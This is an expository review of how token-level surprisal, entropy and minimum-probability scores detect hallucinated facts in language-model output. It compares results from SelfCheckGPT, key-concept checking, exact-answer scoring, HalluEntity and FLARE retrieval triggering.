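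Counts by Yeom and colleagues suggest that other answers also often go wrong after the first token. They gave nine chat models short factual questions and looked for wrong answers where the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In most of these cases, the model wrote a fitting first token and went wrong later, as with Adam Levine. Such cases made up 12% of all wrong answers for the smallest Llama model and 37% for the largest. Some of them may be accidental matches, since a first token can be as short as the letter "C".

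In longer responses, the tokens that give the answer must also be found. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines the exact answer tokens as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford". The paper tested the minimum logit, a logit being the raw score that a model converts into a probability. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the minimum had an AUROC of 63% over the whole response and 75% over the exact answer tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 74% and 79%. But on Winobias, which tests whom a pronoun refers to, using only the exact answer tokens lowered Mistral's AUROC from 59% to 53%.

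Orgad and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal states, and these worked better at the last answer token than at the first. Token probabilities showed the opposite pattern, possibly because each one covers only a single step, while the internal state at the last token can reflect the complete name.

### Finding a guess and finding an error

A single surprising token is good evidence that the model could easily have written something else. It is evidence of a false statement only if the alternatives make conflicting claims and the model's probabilities roughly match how often it is right. If both conditions hold, a name with a probability of 0.048 is wrong about 95 times in 100.

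The first assumption often fails because the model can also be uncertain about wording. Suppose that after "designed by" it gives "the" a probability of 0.90, as the start of "the engineer Karl Brandt", and gives "Karl" 0.08. If "Karl" is sampled, its surprisal is again 2.53, even though the model may have put little probability on any other designer. Rare but correct words cause similar false alarms.

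A model also splits probability among different names for the same thing. For a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, Yeom and colleagues found that about half the probability lay on the first tokens of accepted names, with 0.244 on "Saint", 0.131 on "C" and 0.115 on "St". The most probable token was "Mos", at 0.312, so greedy decoding began a wrong answer. The entropy was high partly because the right answer had several accepted names.

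Yeom and colleagues also checked whether the spike distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. They had a Qwen model answer 500 questions in full sentences and aligned the responses at the token where the answer began. Entropy peaked at that token in both the correct and the hallucinated responses. It was higher on average in the hallucinated ones, but the two distributions overlapped heavily, and the difference at that token was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The token with the maximum entropy in the response was the answer token in only 20% of cases, and was within one step of it in 32%.

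Yeh and colleagues' biographies show the effect on ordinary prose. They scored the text with other models by teacher forcing and averaged the surprisal within each labeled unit. With Llama 3 8B the AUROC was 57%, and the best threshold flagged far too many true units. Averaging within a unit and scoring another model's text both weaken the method. Surprisal also raised more false alarms among the first six words of a sentence and missed more errors towards the end, where false units were most common. False units contained 9% of the first six words and 36% of the last six.

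## Average and maximum scores as baselines for hallucination detection

Arithmetic can tell us when a mean hides an error and when a maximum raises a false alarm, but finding out which happens more often requires testing on real text. Manakul and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2023, using the average and maximum of both surprisal and entropy as baselines for *SelfCheckGPT*. They wanted to show that comparing many sampled responses works better, but later work on detectors has kept reusing the baselines.

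### Why surprisal and entropy can disagree

Manakul and colleagues explain the idea behind both scores with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has seen Messi's name many times in training puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally likely, so whichever one the model writes is probably made up. Surprisal and entropy are both high in the second case, and they rise and fall together in most text.

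They can also separate, as the "Karl" and "Otto" example showed. Now take two positions where the top token has a probability of 0.5. At one, a single rival has the other 0.5. At the other, a hundred rivals have 0.005 each. The entropies are

$$0.5\ln 2 + 0.5\ln 2 = 0.69$$

and

$$0.5\ln 2 + 100 \times 0.005 \times \ln 200 = 0.35 + 2.65 = 3.00.$$

If the model writes the top token, that token's surprisal is 0.69 in both cases. If the model's probabilities match how often it is right, the token is also wrong half the time in both cases. Surprisal therefore gives the two tokens the same risk, while entropy is more than four times as high for the second.

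Entropy has an advantage when the model samples. At the second position, half of all draws have a surprisal of 0.69 and half have a surprisal of 5.30. Entropy is the average surprisal over those draws, so it measures the model's uncertainty at that position, regardless of which token it sampled. It is less useful for judging whether the sampled token is wrong.

### What a top-five list does to entropy

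GPT-3's interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so Manakul and colleagues computed entropy from those. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5. If one rival has the other 0.5, the five tokens cover all the probability. If a hundred rivals share it equally, the five tokens cover only 0.52, and the entropy depends on how one treats the missing 0.48.

| Tokens used | One rival at 0.5 | A hundred rivals at 0.005 |
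|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Top five, probabilities unchanged | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Top five, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Top five, with the rest as a single extra token | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Both simple shortcuts reverse the order, so the more uncertain position looks safer. Rescaling distorts the comparison most here because it raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.96.

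The shortcuts fail differently when the distribution is flat. If a hundred tokens each have probability 0.01, the true entropy is 4.61. Without rescaling, the five listed tokens contribute only 0.23, so a highly uncertain position looks nearly certain. With rescaling, the entropy is 1.61, the logarithm of 5. This is the maximum for five tokens, so all very flat distributions get about the same score.

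Treating the missing probability as one extra token is safer. Merging tokens can never raise entropy, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. This method also restores the right order in the table. But the bound can still be far too low, as it is for the flat distribution, where it is only 0.28.

### The GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues chose 238 people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since withdrawn) write a Wikipedia-style passage about each. Annotators judged 516 of the sentences accurate and 1,392 false. Of the false sentences, they marked 761 as major inaccurate, meaning the sentence had little to do with the real person, and 631 as minor inaccurate, meaning it contained some false information.

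These labels define three tasks. The first is to find every false sentence, whether the error is major or minor. The second is to find only major errors, excluding passages in which every sentence has one, which leaves 1,632 sentences. The third is to find accurate sentences by ranking sentences from lowest to highest risk score. The figures are AUC-PR values.

| Score | False sentences | Major errors only | Accurate sentences |
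|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 |
| Average surprisal | 83.21 | **38.89** | **53.97** |
| Maximum surprisal | **87.51** | 35.88 | 50.46 |
| Average entropy | 80.73 | 37.09 | 52.07 |
| Maximum entropy | 85.75 | 32.43 | 50.27 |

Maximum surprisal was the best of the four scores at finding false sentences, and average surprisal was the best at the other two tasks. Guessing gets very different results in the three columns, so the scores can be compared by how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect 100 each one closes. Maximum surprisal closes 54%, 9% and 32% of the gap, and average surprisal closes 38%, 13% and 37%. None of the four was much use at separating major errors from the rest.

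The better score differs between the first and third columns, although both tasks use the same sentences, labels and ranking, read from opposite ends. AUROC would be the same in both directions, so it would have hidden this difference. AUC-PR gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so the results show that the maximum was more reliable among the sentences it rated riskiest, and the average among those it rated safest.

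The earlier examples suggest why. A very improbable token is a fairly good sign that a sentence is false, which makes the maximum useful for finding the riskiest sentences. But a true sentence with one rare but correct surname also has a high maximum, which removes it from the safest group, while its average hardly changes. This is an inference from how the scores work, and Manakul and colleagues didn't test it.

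The results for detecting major errors also fit the dilution argument. In that task, a sentence with one wrong date counts as a negative because the error is minor. The maximum can't distinguish that sentence from one that is invented throughout, since a single improbable token is enough to give either a high score. The average at least reflects how many tokens are improbable.

Surprisal did better than entropy in all three columns, for both the average and the maximum. This may be partly because the top-five list distorts entropy, most of all at uncertain positions, but doesn't affect surprisal. The experiment can't show how large this effect is, because nobody outside OpenAI could compute GPT-3's full entropies.

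### From sentences to whole passages

Manakul and colleagues also gave each passage a single score and compared it with a human grade. The grade was the mean over the passage's sentences, with a major error counted as 1, a minor error as 0.5 and an accurate sentence as 0.

For average surprisal, the passage score is the mean over all its tokens. For maximum surprisal, they took the maximum within each sentence and then averaged over the sentences. If $s_{ij}$ is the surprisal of token $j$ in sentence $i$, and the passage has $I$ sentences, the score is

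$$\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \max_j s_{ij}.$$

If the bridge sentence appears with nine other sentences of thirteen tokens each, all with a surprisal of 0.1 per token, the passage score is $(2.53 + 9 \times 0.1)/10 = 0.343$. It would be 0.100 if the bridge sentence were as predictable as the others. The invented designer and the doubtful year therefore raise this score by 0.243, compared with only 0.038 for the plain mean. An error still counts for less in a longer passage, but its weight is divided by the number of sentences instead of the number of tokens.

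Taking one maximum over the entire passage would avoid the dilution but would suit this task badly, because the human grade measures how much of the passage is wrong. A passage with one invented name could have the same maximum as a passage with ten, but the annotators would grade them very differently.

The Pearson correlation with the human grades, multiplied by 100, was 57.83 for maximum surprisal, 57.04 for average surprisal, 55.52 for average entropy and 52.48 for maximum entropy. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the passages, was 55.69 for maximum surprisal and 53.93 for average surprisal. On 238 passages, these differences are too small to show that one rule is better. Even maximum surprisal, which had the highest correlation, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human grades.

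### When another model supplies the probabilities

Manakul and colleagues tested how well a proxy model works by computing the same four scores on GPT-3's passages using probabilities from LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta.

| Score | Correlation with GPT-3's own probabilities | Correlation with LLaMA-30B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 57.04 | 21.72 |
| Maximum surprisal | 57.83 | −22.83 |
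| Average entropy | 55.52 | 33.80 |
| Maximum entropy | 52.48 | 35.57 |

All four scores fell, and the correlation for maximum surprisal became negative, so passages with more errors tended to get lower risk scores. On single sentences, maximum surprisal had an AUC-PR of 74.01 for finding the false ones, about one point above guessing.

Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in style. A phrase that GPT-3 uses often may be unusual for LLaMA, so an ordinary word can get a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. The maximum is especially sensitive to this, since one such word determines the score. Style differences alone don't explain the negative sign. GPT-3 may have written precise names and dates for people it had learned a lot about and vague career summaries for others. The precise passages would be more accurate, but a second model with different knowledge would also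 give them lower probabilities.

With the proxy, entropy beat surprisal, the reverse of the result with GPT-3's own probabilities. The definitions explain this quite well. Surprisal on a proxy depends on both models, because it uses the probability LLaMA assigns to a token GPT-3 chose. Entropy ignores the chosen token and measures only how uncertain LLaMA was after reading the text so far. Two models can easily be uncertain at the same places even when they prefer different words.

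Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, returned to the same 1,908 sentences and blamed the scores, not the proxy. They added the two signals together at each token:

$$h_t = s_t + e^{H_t}.$$

The exponential of entropy is the number of equally likely choices that would give the same uncertainty. In the two cases above, it is 2 for the single rival and 20 for the hundred rivals. Exponentiating increases high values the most, so even an average of $h_t$ depends heavily on the few positions where the model was most uncertain. With LLaMA-30B again, the plain average over all tokens correlated with the human grades at 51.03, far above the 21.72 and 33.80 that Manakul and colleagues got from average surprisal and average entropy. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the exponential.

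They then added corrections one at a time. Counting only names and nouns raised the correlation to 56.07. Passing some of a doubtful word's risk on to later words that depend on it raised it to 59.08. The largest increase, to 76.82, came from inserting a label such as "date" before each name or number, so that the model compares 1992 with other dates and not with every word that could follow "was born in". A final adjustment for rare tokens gave 77.15. With all the corrections, the AUC-PR was 89.79 for false sentences, slightly above the 87.51 of GPT-3's own maximum surprisal, and 65.69 for accurate sentences.

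So a proxy can work, but not through the minimum token probability alone. Zhang and colleagues tried 22 proxy models and found that larger ones generally did better within a family, although LLaMA-65B was slightly behind LLaMA-30B on four of the five measures. They also note that a proxy may not know facts more recent than its training data. They show how the method's two adjustable settings affect results on these same biographies, so the best figures may be a little optimistic.

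### The least frequent word and the other sampling methods

Manakul and colleagues proposed black-box detectors that sample 20 more passages from the same prompt and check whether the samples agree with the original. The simplest detector is close to the maximum rule because it gives each sentence the surprisal of its least frequent word. It estimates word probabilities from counts in the original and the 20 samples combined.

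Suppose GPT-3 wrote the bridge sentence and 20 variants of it, each thirteen tokens long, for a total of 273 tokens. If "bridge" appears once in every version, its frequency is 21 in 273 and its surprisal is 2.56. If the samples name other designers and "Karl" appears only in the original, its frequency is 1 in 273 and its surprisal is 5.61. If all 21 versions named Karl, his name would have the same surprisal as "bridge". The count doesn't capture grammar or word order, but it also doesn't give a high surprisal to a rare surname that the model repeats every time.

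| Method | False sentences, AUC-PR | Accurate sentences, AUC-PR | Correlation with passage grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum surprisal, GPT-3 | 87.51 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| Average surprisal, GPT-3 | 83.21 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| Sentence similarity across samples | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Questions answered from the samples | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| Least frequent word across samples | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
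| Contradiction detector on the samples | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| ChatGPT as judge of the samples | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Counting words beat GPT-3's own probabilities on accurate sentences and on passages, but not on false sentences. Only the methods in the last two rows, which use a second trained model, won by a clear margin. One uses a classifier trained to recognize contradictions, and the other asks ChatGPT whether each sample supports each sentence. ChatGPT scored 5.9 points above maximum surprisal on false sentences and 13.1 points above average surprisal on accurate ones.

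That lead took 38,160 queries to judge 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each, on top of generating the samples. Zhang and colleagues note that the ChatGPT results were added later, in June 2023. In the figures they copied from the earlier version, the best sampling method scored 87.33 on false sentences even when it combined several techniques, slightly below maximum surprisal. Maximum surprisal takes almost no extra computation for a user who can see the token probabilities.

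### The same scores on newer models

Later papers mostly kept the averages. *VIB-Probe* (2026), which detects hallucinations in models that describe images, uses average surprisal and average entropy as baselines, called AvgProb and AvgEnt. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) studies the same kind of model and uses the same names, but applies them to a single token. Its AvgProb is therefore that token's surprisal, which is both the average and the maximum.

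*HD-NDEs* defines all four scores in its appendix, crediting Manakul and colleagues, but its results tables include only the two averages. The paper compares these averages with its own trained detector, which tracks a model's internal states through a sentence, on six open models including Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Part of the test uses short statements about companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions. GPT-4o wrote a false version of each true statement, changing as little as possible, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models.

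| Statements about | Average surprisal | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| Scientific facts | 58.1% | 52.7% |
| Cities | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| Inventions | 52.3% | 46.7% |

Average surprisal beat average entropy in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. These models are open, so their full distributions are available, not just a top-five list. Truncation alone is therefore less likely to explain why surprisal did better on GPT-3. On four sets of questions and answers, both averages scored between 41% and 57%, near or below guessing.

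The test puts an average at a disadvantage for two reasons. The six models didn't write the statements, so each serves only as a proxy. A true statement and its false counterpart also often differ by only a word or two, and averaging dilutes that difference. The maximum is most likely to help in such cases, so its absence from the tables is a real loss. The corrected method of Zhang and colleagues, which *HD-NDEs* includes as a baseline called EUBHD, did little better on these statements, with AUROCs from 52.5% to 61.1%. On the question-and-answer sets, it reached 70.3% to 81.7%.

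Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly retested the extremes in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. They had Llama 3 8B answer 200 broad questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects, and split the answers into single claims. The model then wrote Google searches for each claim and judged whether the results supported it. This gave 2,394 factual claims and 223 hallucinated ones, and they used 223 of each. For every claim, they found the matching words in the original answer and computed the averages and extremes of token probability and entropy, as well as averages over several of the worst tokens.

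None of the scores separated the two groups reliably better than guessing. Restricting the scores to tokens in names didn't help. Qin and colleagues explain that a token's probability reflects the model's confidence in how it words a claim, and that a claim can be worded in many ways. They acknowledge that this contradicts the results on GPT-3, where the probabilities did track factual accuracy.

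The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. GPT-3's biographies covered people it had plenty of information about and people it had almost none about, so some passages were wrong from start to finish, and uncertainty is easier to detect when nearly everything a model writes is a guess. The Llama answers were mostly right, with single false claims among true ones. Qin and colleagues also judged the scores from histograms, which can hide a modest difference, and their labels came from the model under test. The labels still carried some information, because on a larger set built the same way, the sampling method of Manakul and colleagues classified claims with a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and a version of Llama trained on labeled claims reached 76.1%.

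The practical value of a score depends on how much of the text is false, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose a threshold catches 60% of false sentences and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If 73% of sentences are false, as in the GPT-3 biographies, 89% of the flagged sentences are false. If 8.5% are false, as among the Llama claims before balancing, only 22% of the flagged sentences are.

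## Scoring only the key concepts of a sentence

In the bridge sentence, the designer's name and the year are four of the thirteen tokens but account for 85% of the surprisal. The other nine tokens are mostly grammar, and an unusual word among them can cause a false alarm even when every fact is right. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed scoring only the key concepts, which are spans that state a checkable fact, such as a name, date or place. They used the scores to decide which facts to look up while GPT-3.5 was still generating text.

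### Checking facts while the model writes

The procedure handles one sentence at a time. In the paper's example, a user asks for an article about Rick Mahler, and the model's reply describes him as a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.

The next step is to extract the key concepts, here "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida". Varshney and colleagues tried an entity tool, which extracts names, dates and places, and a keyword tool, which picks out important words of any kind. They also tried instructing the model to list the important phrases. The table shows what each method found in a sentence about a man who worked as a lawyer for the PGA Tour after college and became its deputy commissioner in 1989.

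| Method | Concepts found |
|---|---|
| Entity tool | the PGA Tour, Tour, 1989 |
| Keyword tool | college, worked, lawyer, PGA, Tour, eventually, Tour, Deputy Commissioner |
| Instructing the model | college, lawyer, PGA Tour, Deputy Commissioner, 1989 |

The entity tool misses both jobs. The keyword tool finds them but adds "worked" and "eventually" and misses the year. Varshney and colleagues preferred instructing the model to identify the concepts, which also needs no extra software. GPT-3.5's sentences averaged 18.6 words and 3.3 concepts of 1.8 words each, so scoring only the concepts ignores more than two thirds of the words.

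Each concept then gets a score based on its token probabilities. To check a doubtful concept, the model turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida. A program searches Bing for the question and adds the results to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Varshney and colleagues also tested a version without the search, in which the model answers from memory.

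The program checks the concepts one by one, starting with the lowest score, and stops at the first that fails. In the illustration, the birth year passes and the birthplace fails. The model then uses the search results to rewrite the sentence, changing the birthplace to Austin, Texas. The corrected sentence replaces the original, and the model continues from there.

Correcting each sentence immediately is meant to stop errors from spreading. False statements tended to follow other false statements in the GPT-3.5 articles and in Chakrabarti's later data.

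The probability score only selects which concepts to check. If a provider hides the token probabilities, the program can check every concept instead. For an average sentence in which every concept passes, that takes about 3.3 searches and 6.5 extra calls to the model, since each concept needs one call to write the question and another to answer it. The main benefit of the score is therefore fewer searches and calls.

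### Three scores for a concept

Suppose a concept has $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Varshney and colleagues compared the average, the normalized product and the minimum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \min_i\, p_i .$$

For all three scores, a low value signals a risk of hallucination. The normalized product ranks concepts by risk exactly as mean surprisal does. The three scores can differ only on concepts with more than one token.

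Varshney and colleagues preferred the minimum token probability and gave the name of the US president as an example. If a model is unsure who the president is, it gives "Joe" a low probability. It then gives "Biden" a high probability because "Biden" so often follows "Joe", and in the other two scores this high probability hides the low one.

The paper gives no numbers for this example, but suppose the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.99. The average is 0.55, the normalized product 0.31 and the minimum 0.10. The probability of the whole name is $0.10 \times 0.99 = 0.099$, almost the same as the minimum. So when one token determines the rest of a name, the minimum closely approximates the probability of the whole name.

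The minimum works less well when the uncertainty is spread over several tokens. A name whose two tokens each have a probability of 0.30 has a total probability of 0.09, slightly lower than that of "Joe Biden", but its minimum of 0.30 makes it look much safer. The product of the token probabilities would rank these two names correctly, but it makes long concepts look riskier than short ones.

The bridge sentence has two concepts that can be checked, the designer and the year.

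| Concept | Token probabilities | Average | Normalized product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Brandt | 0.08, 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1937 | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

If every concept that scores below 0.3 is checked, the minimum selects both, the normalized product selects only the name and the average selects neither. A user could set a different threshold for each score, but the average can also rank concepts in the wrong order. A two-token concept with a probability of 0.33 at each token has an average of 0.33, so the average ranks it as riskier than "Karl Brandt". Yet the model gave that concept a total probability of 0.109, more than twice the 0.048 it gave the name.

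The concept filter doesn't change the minimum for the bridge sentence as a whole, because "Karl" is the least likely token with or without it. The filter helps when the least likely token states no fact. Suppose the model also writes, correctly, "The viaduct was conceived by Anna Lindt and opened in 1934." It gives "conceived" a probability of 0.04 and every token of the name and year at least 0.70. The minimum over all tokens is 0.04, which makes this true sentence look riskier than the false one about the bridge. The minimum over the concept tokens is at least 0.70, so the true sentence correctly looks less risky.

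A rare but correct surname still raises a false alarm, because it is part of a key concept. The filter also ignores uncertainty about how the concepts are connected. If the model gave similar probabilities to "designed" and "financed", the sentence could be false even though the name and the year both belong to the bridge's history.

### The results with GPT-3.5

Varshney and colleagues tested the pipeline in 2023 on text-davinci-003, which also wrote the biographies that Manakul and colleagues studied. The model has since been withdrawn, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. It wrote articles on 150 topics, including athletes, bands, politicians and films. The researchers chose topics with long Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure subjects. They checked the first five sentences of each generated article against web searches and labeled both the sentences and the concepts in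 them. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if they found no evidence for or against it.

Scoring each sentence by the minimum over all its tokens gave an AUC-PR of 0.568 for finding hallucinated sentences. Taking the minimum over only the concept tokens raised this to 0.623. About 47% of the sentences were hallucinated, so guessing would score about 0.47. Using all tokens closes 18% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score of 1, and using only concept tokens closes 28%.

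The filter helped, but the signal stayed weak. Maximum surprisal over all tokens closed 54% of the gap on the biographies by the same model. The two studies differ in topics and labeling rules, which seem to matter at least as much as the filter.

For individual concepts, the minimum had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the average or the normalized product. Varshney and colleagues plot the three curves but don't state the areas, so it is hard to say how large the difference was. Concepts averaged fewer than two words, and the three scores are identical for any concept that is a single token.

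Varshney and colleagues got the paper's best-known detection figure, a recall of about 88%, by checking every concept they had identified, whatever its probability score. The figure therefore measures how well the yes-or-no questions and the web search detect hallucinations, not how well the probability score does.

| What was checked | Source of the answers | False items caught | True items wrongly flagged |
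|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Web search | 88% | 32% |
| Concepts | Model's memory | 46% | 25% |
| Sentences | Web search | 86% | 48% |
| Sentences | Model's memory | 64% | 39% |

Adding the probability filter can only lower the recall, because any false concepts it filters out are never checked. If a threshold sent 70% of the false concepts to the search and the search caught 88% of those, the recall would be 62%.

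The other main result is that the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% when GPT-3.5 wrote without search results to 14.5% with the whole pipeline, including the searches and the rewriting. Rewriting fixed 57.6% of the hallucinated sentences that the check had flagged and introduced an error into 3.1% of the true sentences flagged by mistake.

Catching 86% of the hallucinated sentences and fixing 58% of those would lower their share from 47.5% to only about 24%. The rest of the improvement probably came from later sentences, which no longer built on an earlier error.

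A smaller experiment included a baseline that could also search. On 50 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 54%. It was wrong on 38% with search results for the question in its prompt, and on 26% with the full pipeline. The last two results differ by only six questions, and the difference may come from searching at each step rather than from the choice of concepts. In another small test, on ten topics, 56% of the sentences written by the open model Vicuna-13B were hallucinated without the pipeline and 18% with it.

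### Scoring only the answer

When a user asks a question, one span of the response usually matters more than the other concepts. Orgad and colleagues scored only this span, the exact answer tokens. They ran the test with logits, which gave the figures quoted earlier, and also with token probabilities. The table shows the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gave free-form answers. The mean is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

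| Task | Mean, all tokens | Mean, answer tokens | Minimum, all tokens | Minimum, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60% | 71% | 59% | 74% |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 63% | 72% | 58% | 76% |
| HotpotQA with documents in the prompt | 56% | 66% | 52% | 68% |
| Movies (who played a role) | 61% | 74% | 60% | 73% |
| Math (word problems) | 56% | 71% | 50% | 75% |
| IMDB (is a review positive?) | 54% | 84% | 51% | 84% |
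| Natural Questions with a source in the prompt | 68% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Winobias (whom does a pronoun refer to?) | 58% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Winogrande (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 58% | 46% | 59% | 46% |

Over whole responses, the minimum beat the mean on only one of the ten tasks, Winogrande, by one point. Over the answer tokens alone, it was ahead on five tasks, level on four and behind on one. Restricting scoring to the answer tokens raised the minimum's score by 15 points on TriviaQA and 25 on Math, and the mean's by 11 and 15. As expected from the false-alarm argument, the restriction helps the minimum more, because the least likely token in a long response is often a harmless word.

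The gain disappears on the last four tasks. The minimum's score changes by one point on Natural Questions, NLI and Winobias, and drops from 59% to below chance on Winogrande. In the pronoun tasks, the answer repeats one of the candidates from the prompt, and a model may give either one a high probability once it has started its sentence.

The benefit also depends on the model. For the base version of Mistral 7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the minimum over all tokens already worked well. Restricting it to the answer raised the score only from 82% to 85% on TriviaQA and from 82% to 84% on Math. The base model's responses may contain less text around the answer, leaving little to filter out.

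Scoring only the answer requires finding it in the response first. Orgad and colleagues did this with simple rules for tasks with a fixed set of answers. For open questions, they searched the response for the known correct answer, and if it wasn't there, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct extract the answer. They dropped questions for which five attempts produced no valid span.

A detector in use doesn't know the correct answer, so it couldn't work this way. The method also uses the span that matches the reference text for right answers, but whatever span the model extracted for wrong ones. If extracted spans tend to be longer, their minimum will tend to be lower, which would make the detector look better than it is. Orgad and colleagues did show that answers can be extracted without the reference. On 1,000 TriviaQA responses, four models found the answer in their own output 95% to 99% of the time.

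### Scoring every phrase of a biography

Long texts don't have a single answer span, so a detector must judge many phrases. Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity, the set of labeled ChatGPT biographies described earlier, for this purpose. They started from FActScore, an existing collection of biographies split into short statements and checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o then transferred the verdicts to phrases in the original text, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is labeled true and the place false.

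These phrases, which Yeh and colleagues call entities, cover the whole text, including neutral words such as "he" and "on", which count as true. About 15% of the phrases are false. Each phrase's score is the mean of its token scores, so the study didn't test the minimum that Varshney and colleagues recommend. The phrases average 1.63 words, which limits how much the choice between mean and minimum could matter.

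They compared five token scores. Besides surprisal and entropy, they tested these three:

- Claim-conditioned probability looks at the ten most likely alternatives to each token. It tries to ignore doubt about wording by counting only alternatives that agree with the original claim or contradict it.
- SAR multiplies a token's surprisal by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when the token is removed.
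- Focus is the corrected method of Zhang and colleagues.

The table gives the results with Llama 3 8B as the scoring model. Precision and recall are for the threshold with the highest F1, which combines the two into a single number. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the 15% share of false phrases.

| Score | AUROC | AUC-PR | Precision | Recall | Phrases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
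| Surprisal | 57% | 0.17 | 18% | 74% | 62% |
| Entropy | 57% | 0.18 | 17% | 86% | 78% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 57% | 0.25 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| SAR | 67% | 0.27 | 26% | 51% | 29% |
| Focus | 78% | 0.40 | 38% | 66% | 26% |

Surprisal and entropy flag far too many phrases. Surprisal marks 62% of the text as suspect, and more than four in five of the phrases it marks are true. Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores based only on single-token probabilities over-predict hallucinations.

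The choice of threshold explains part of this. When only 15% of phrases are false, flagging every phrase gives an F1 of 0.26. Surprisal reaches only 0.29 at its best threshold because its scores for true and false phrases overlap heavily. For a score this weak, the best F1 tends to come from a low threshold that flags most of the text. A stricter threshold would flag fewer phrases but miss more of the false ones.

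Choosing another scoring model barely helped. Across 17 open models, all scoring ChatGPT's text rather than their own, the AUROC of surprisal ranged from 54% to 62%. The best result came from phi-2, one of the smallest models, while Llama 3 70B reached 57.4% and Llama 3 8B 56.8%.

Focus did best and is the only one of the five scores that filters by word type. It misses fewer false names than the others, but it also flags many true ones. In one biography, it marked "American" and "A Bronx Tale" as suspect although both were correct. Removing grammatical words doesn't help tell true names from false ones, which is the harder problem.

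SAR makes the opposite error, missing many false names. Deleting "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of a sentence, so SAR gives the token little weight. All the methods performed poorly when errors were rare, with best F1 scores of only around 0.2 in biographies where fewer than 10% of phrases were false.

### Looking things up when a token is improbable

A score that raises many false alarms can still be useful if each one does little harm. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the model's prompt. Searching only at the start may miss facts needed later in a long answer, but searching before every sentence takes time and can bring in irrelevant text.

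Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used the minimum token probability to decide when to search. Their method, FLARE, first has the model draft the next sentence. It keeps the draft if every token has at least a set probability $\theta$. Otherwise, when

$$\min_t\, p_t < \theta,$$

it searches and has the model write the sentence again with the documents in view. A threshold of 0 never triggers a search, and a threshold of 1 triggers one for every sentence. The rule covers all tokens, including those outside key concepts. Unlike the pipeline of Varshney and colleagues, FLARE doesn't check whether the draft was wrong, so a false alarm costs one search and one rewrite.

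FLARE also uses the draft as the search query, so an error in the draft could bring up the wrong pages. In the paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware, and searching for that sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability tokens from the query, or has another model write a question about them, such as which university Biden attended. The two approaches worked about equally well.

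Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003 on up to 500 examples from each of four datasets. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions each require two facts.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No search | 28.2% |
| One search at the start | 39.4% |
| Search every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query | 39.0% |
| Search every sentence, using the draft of the next sentence as the query | 48.8% |
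| FLARE | 51.0% |

Most of the gain came from using the draft as the query, and removing improbable tokens from it added the last two points. The trigger improved accuracy less. Performance stopped rising once about 60% of sentences led to a search, so the trigger mainly prevented unnecessary searches.

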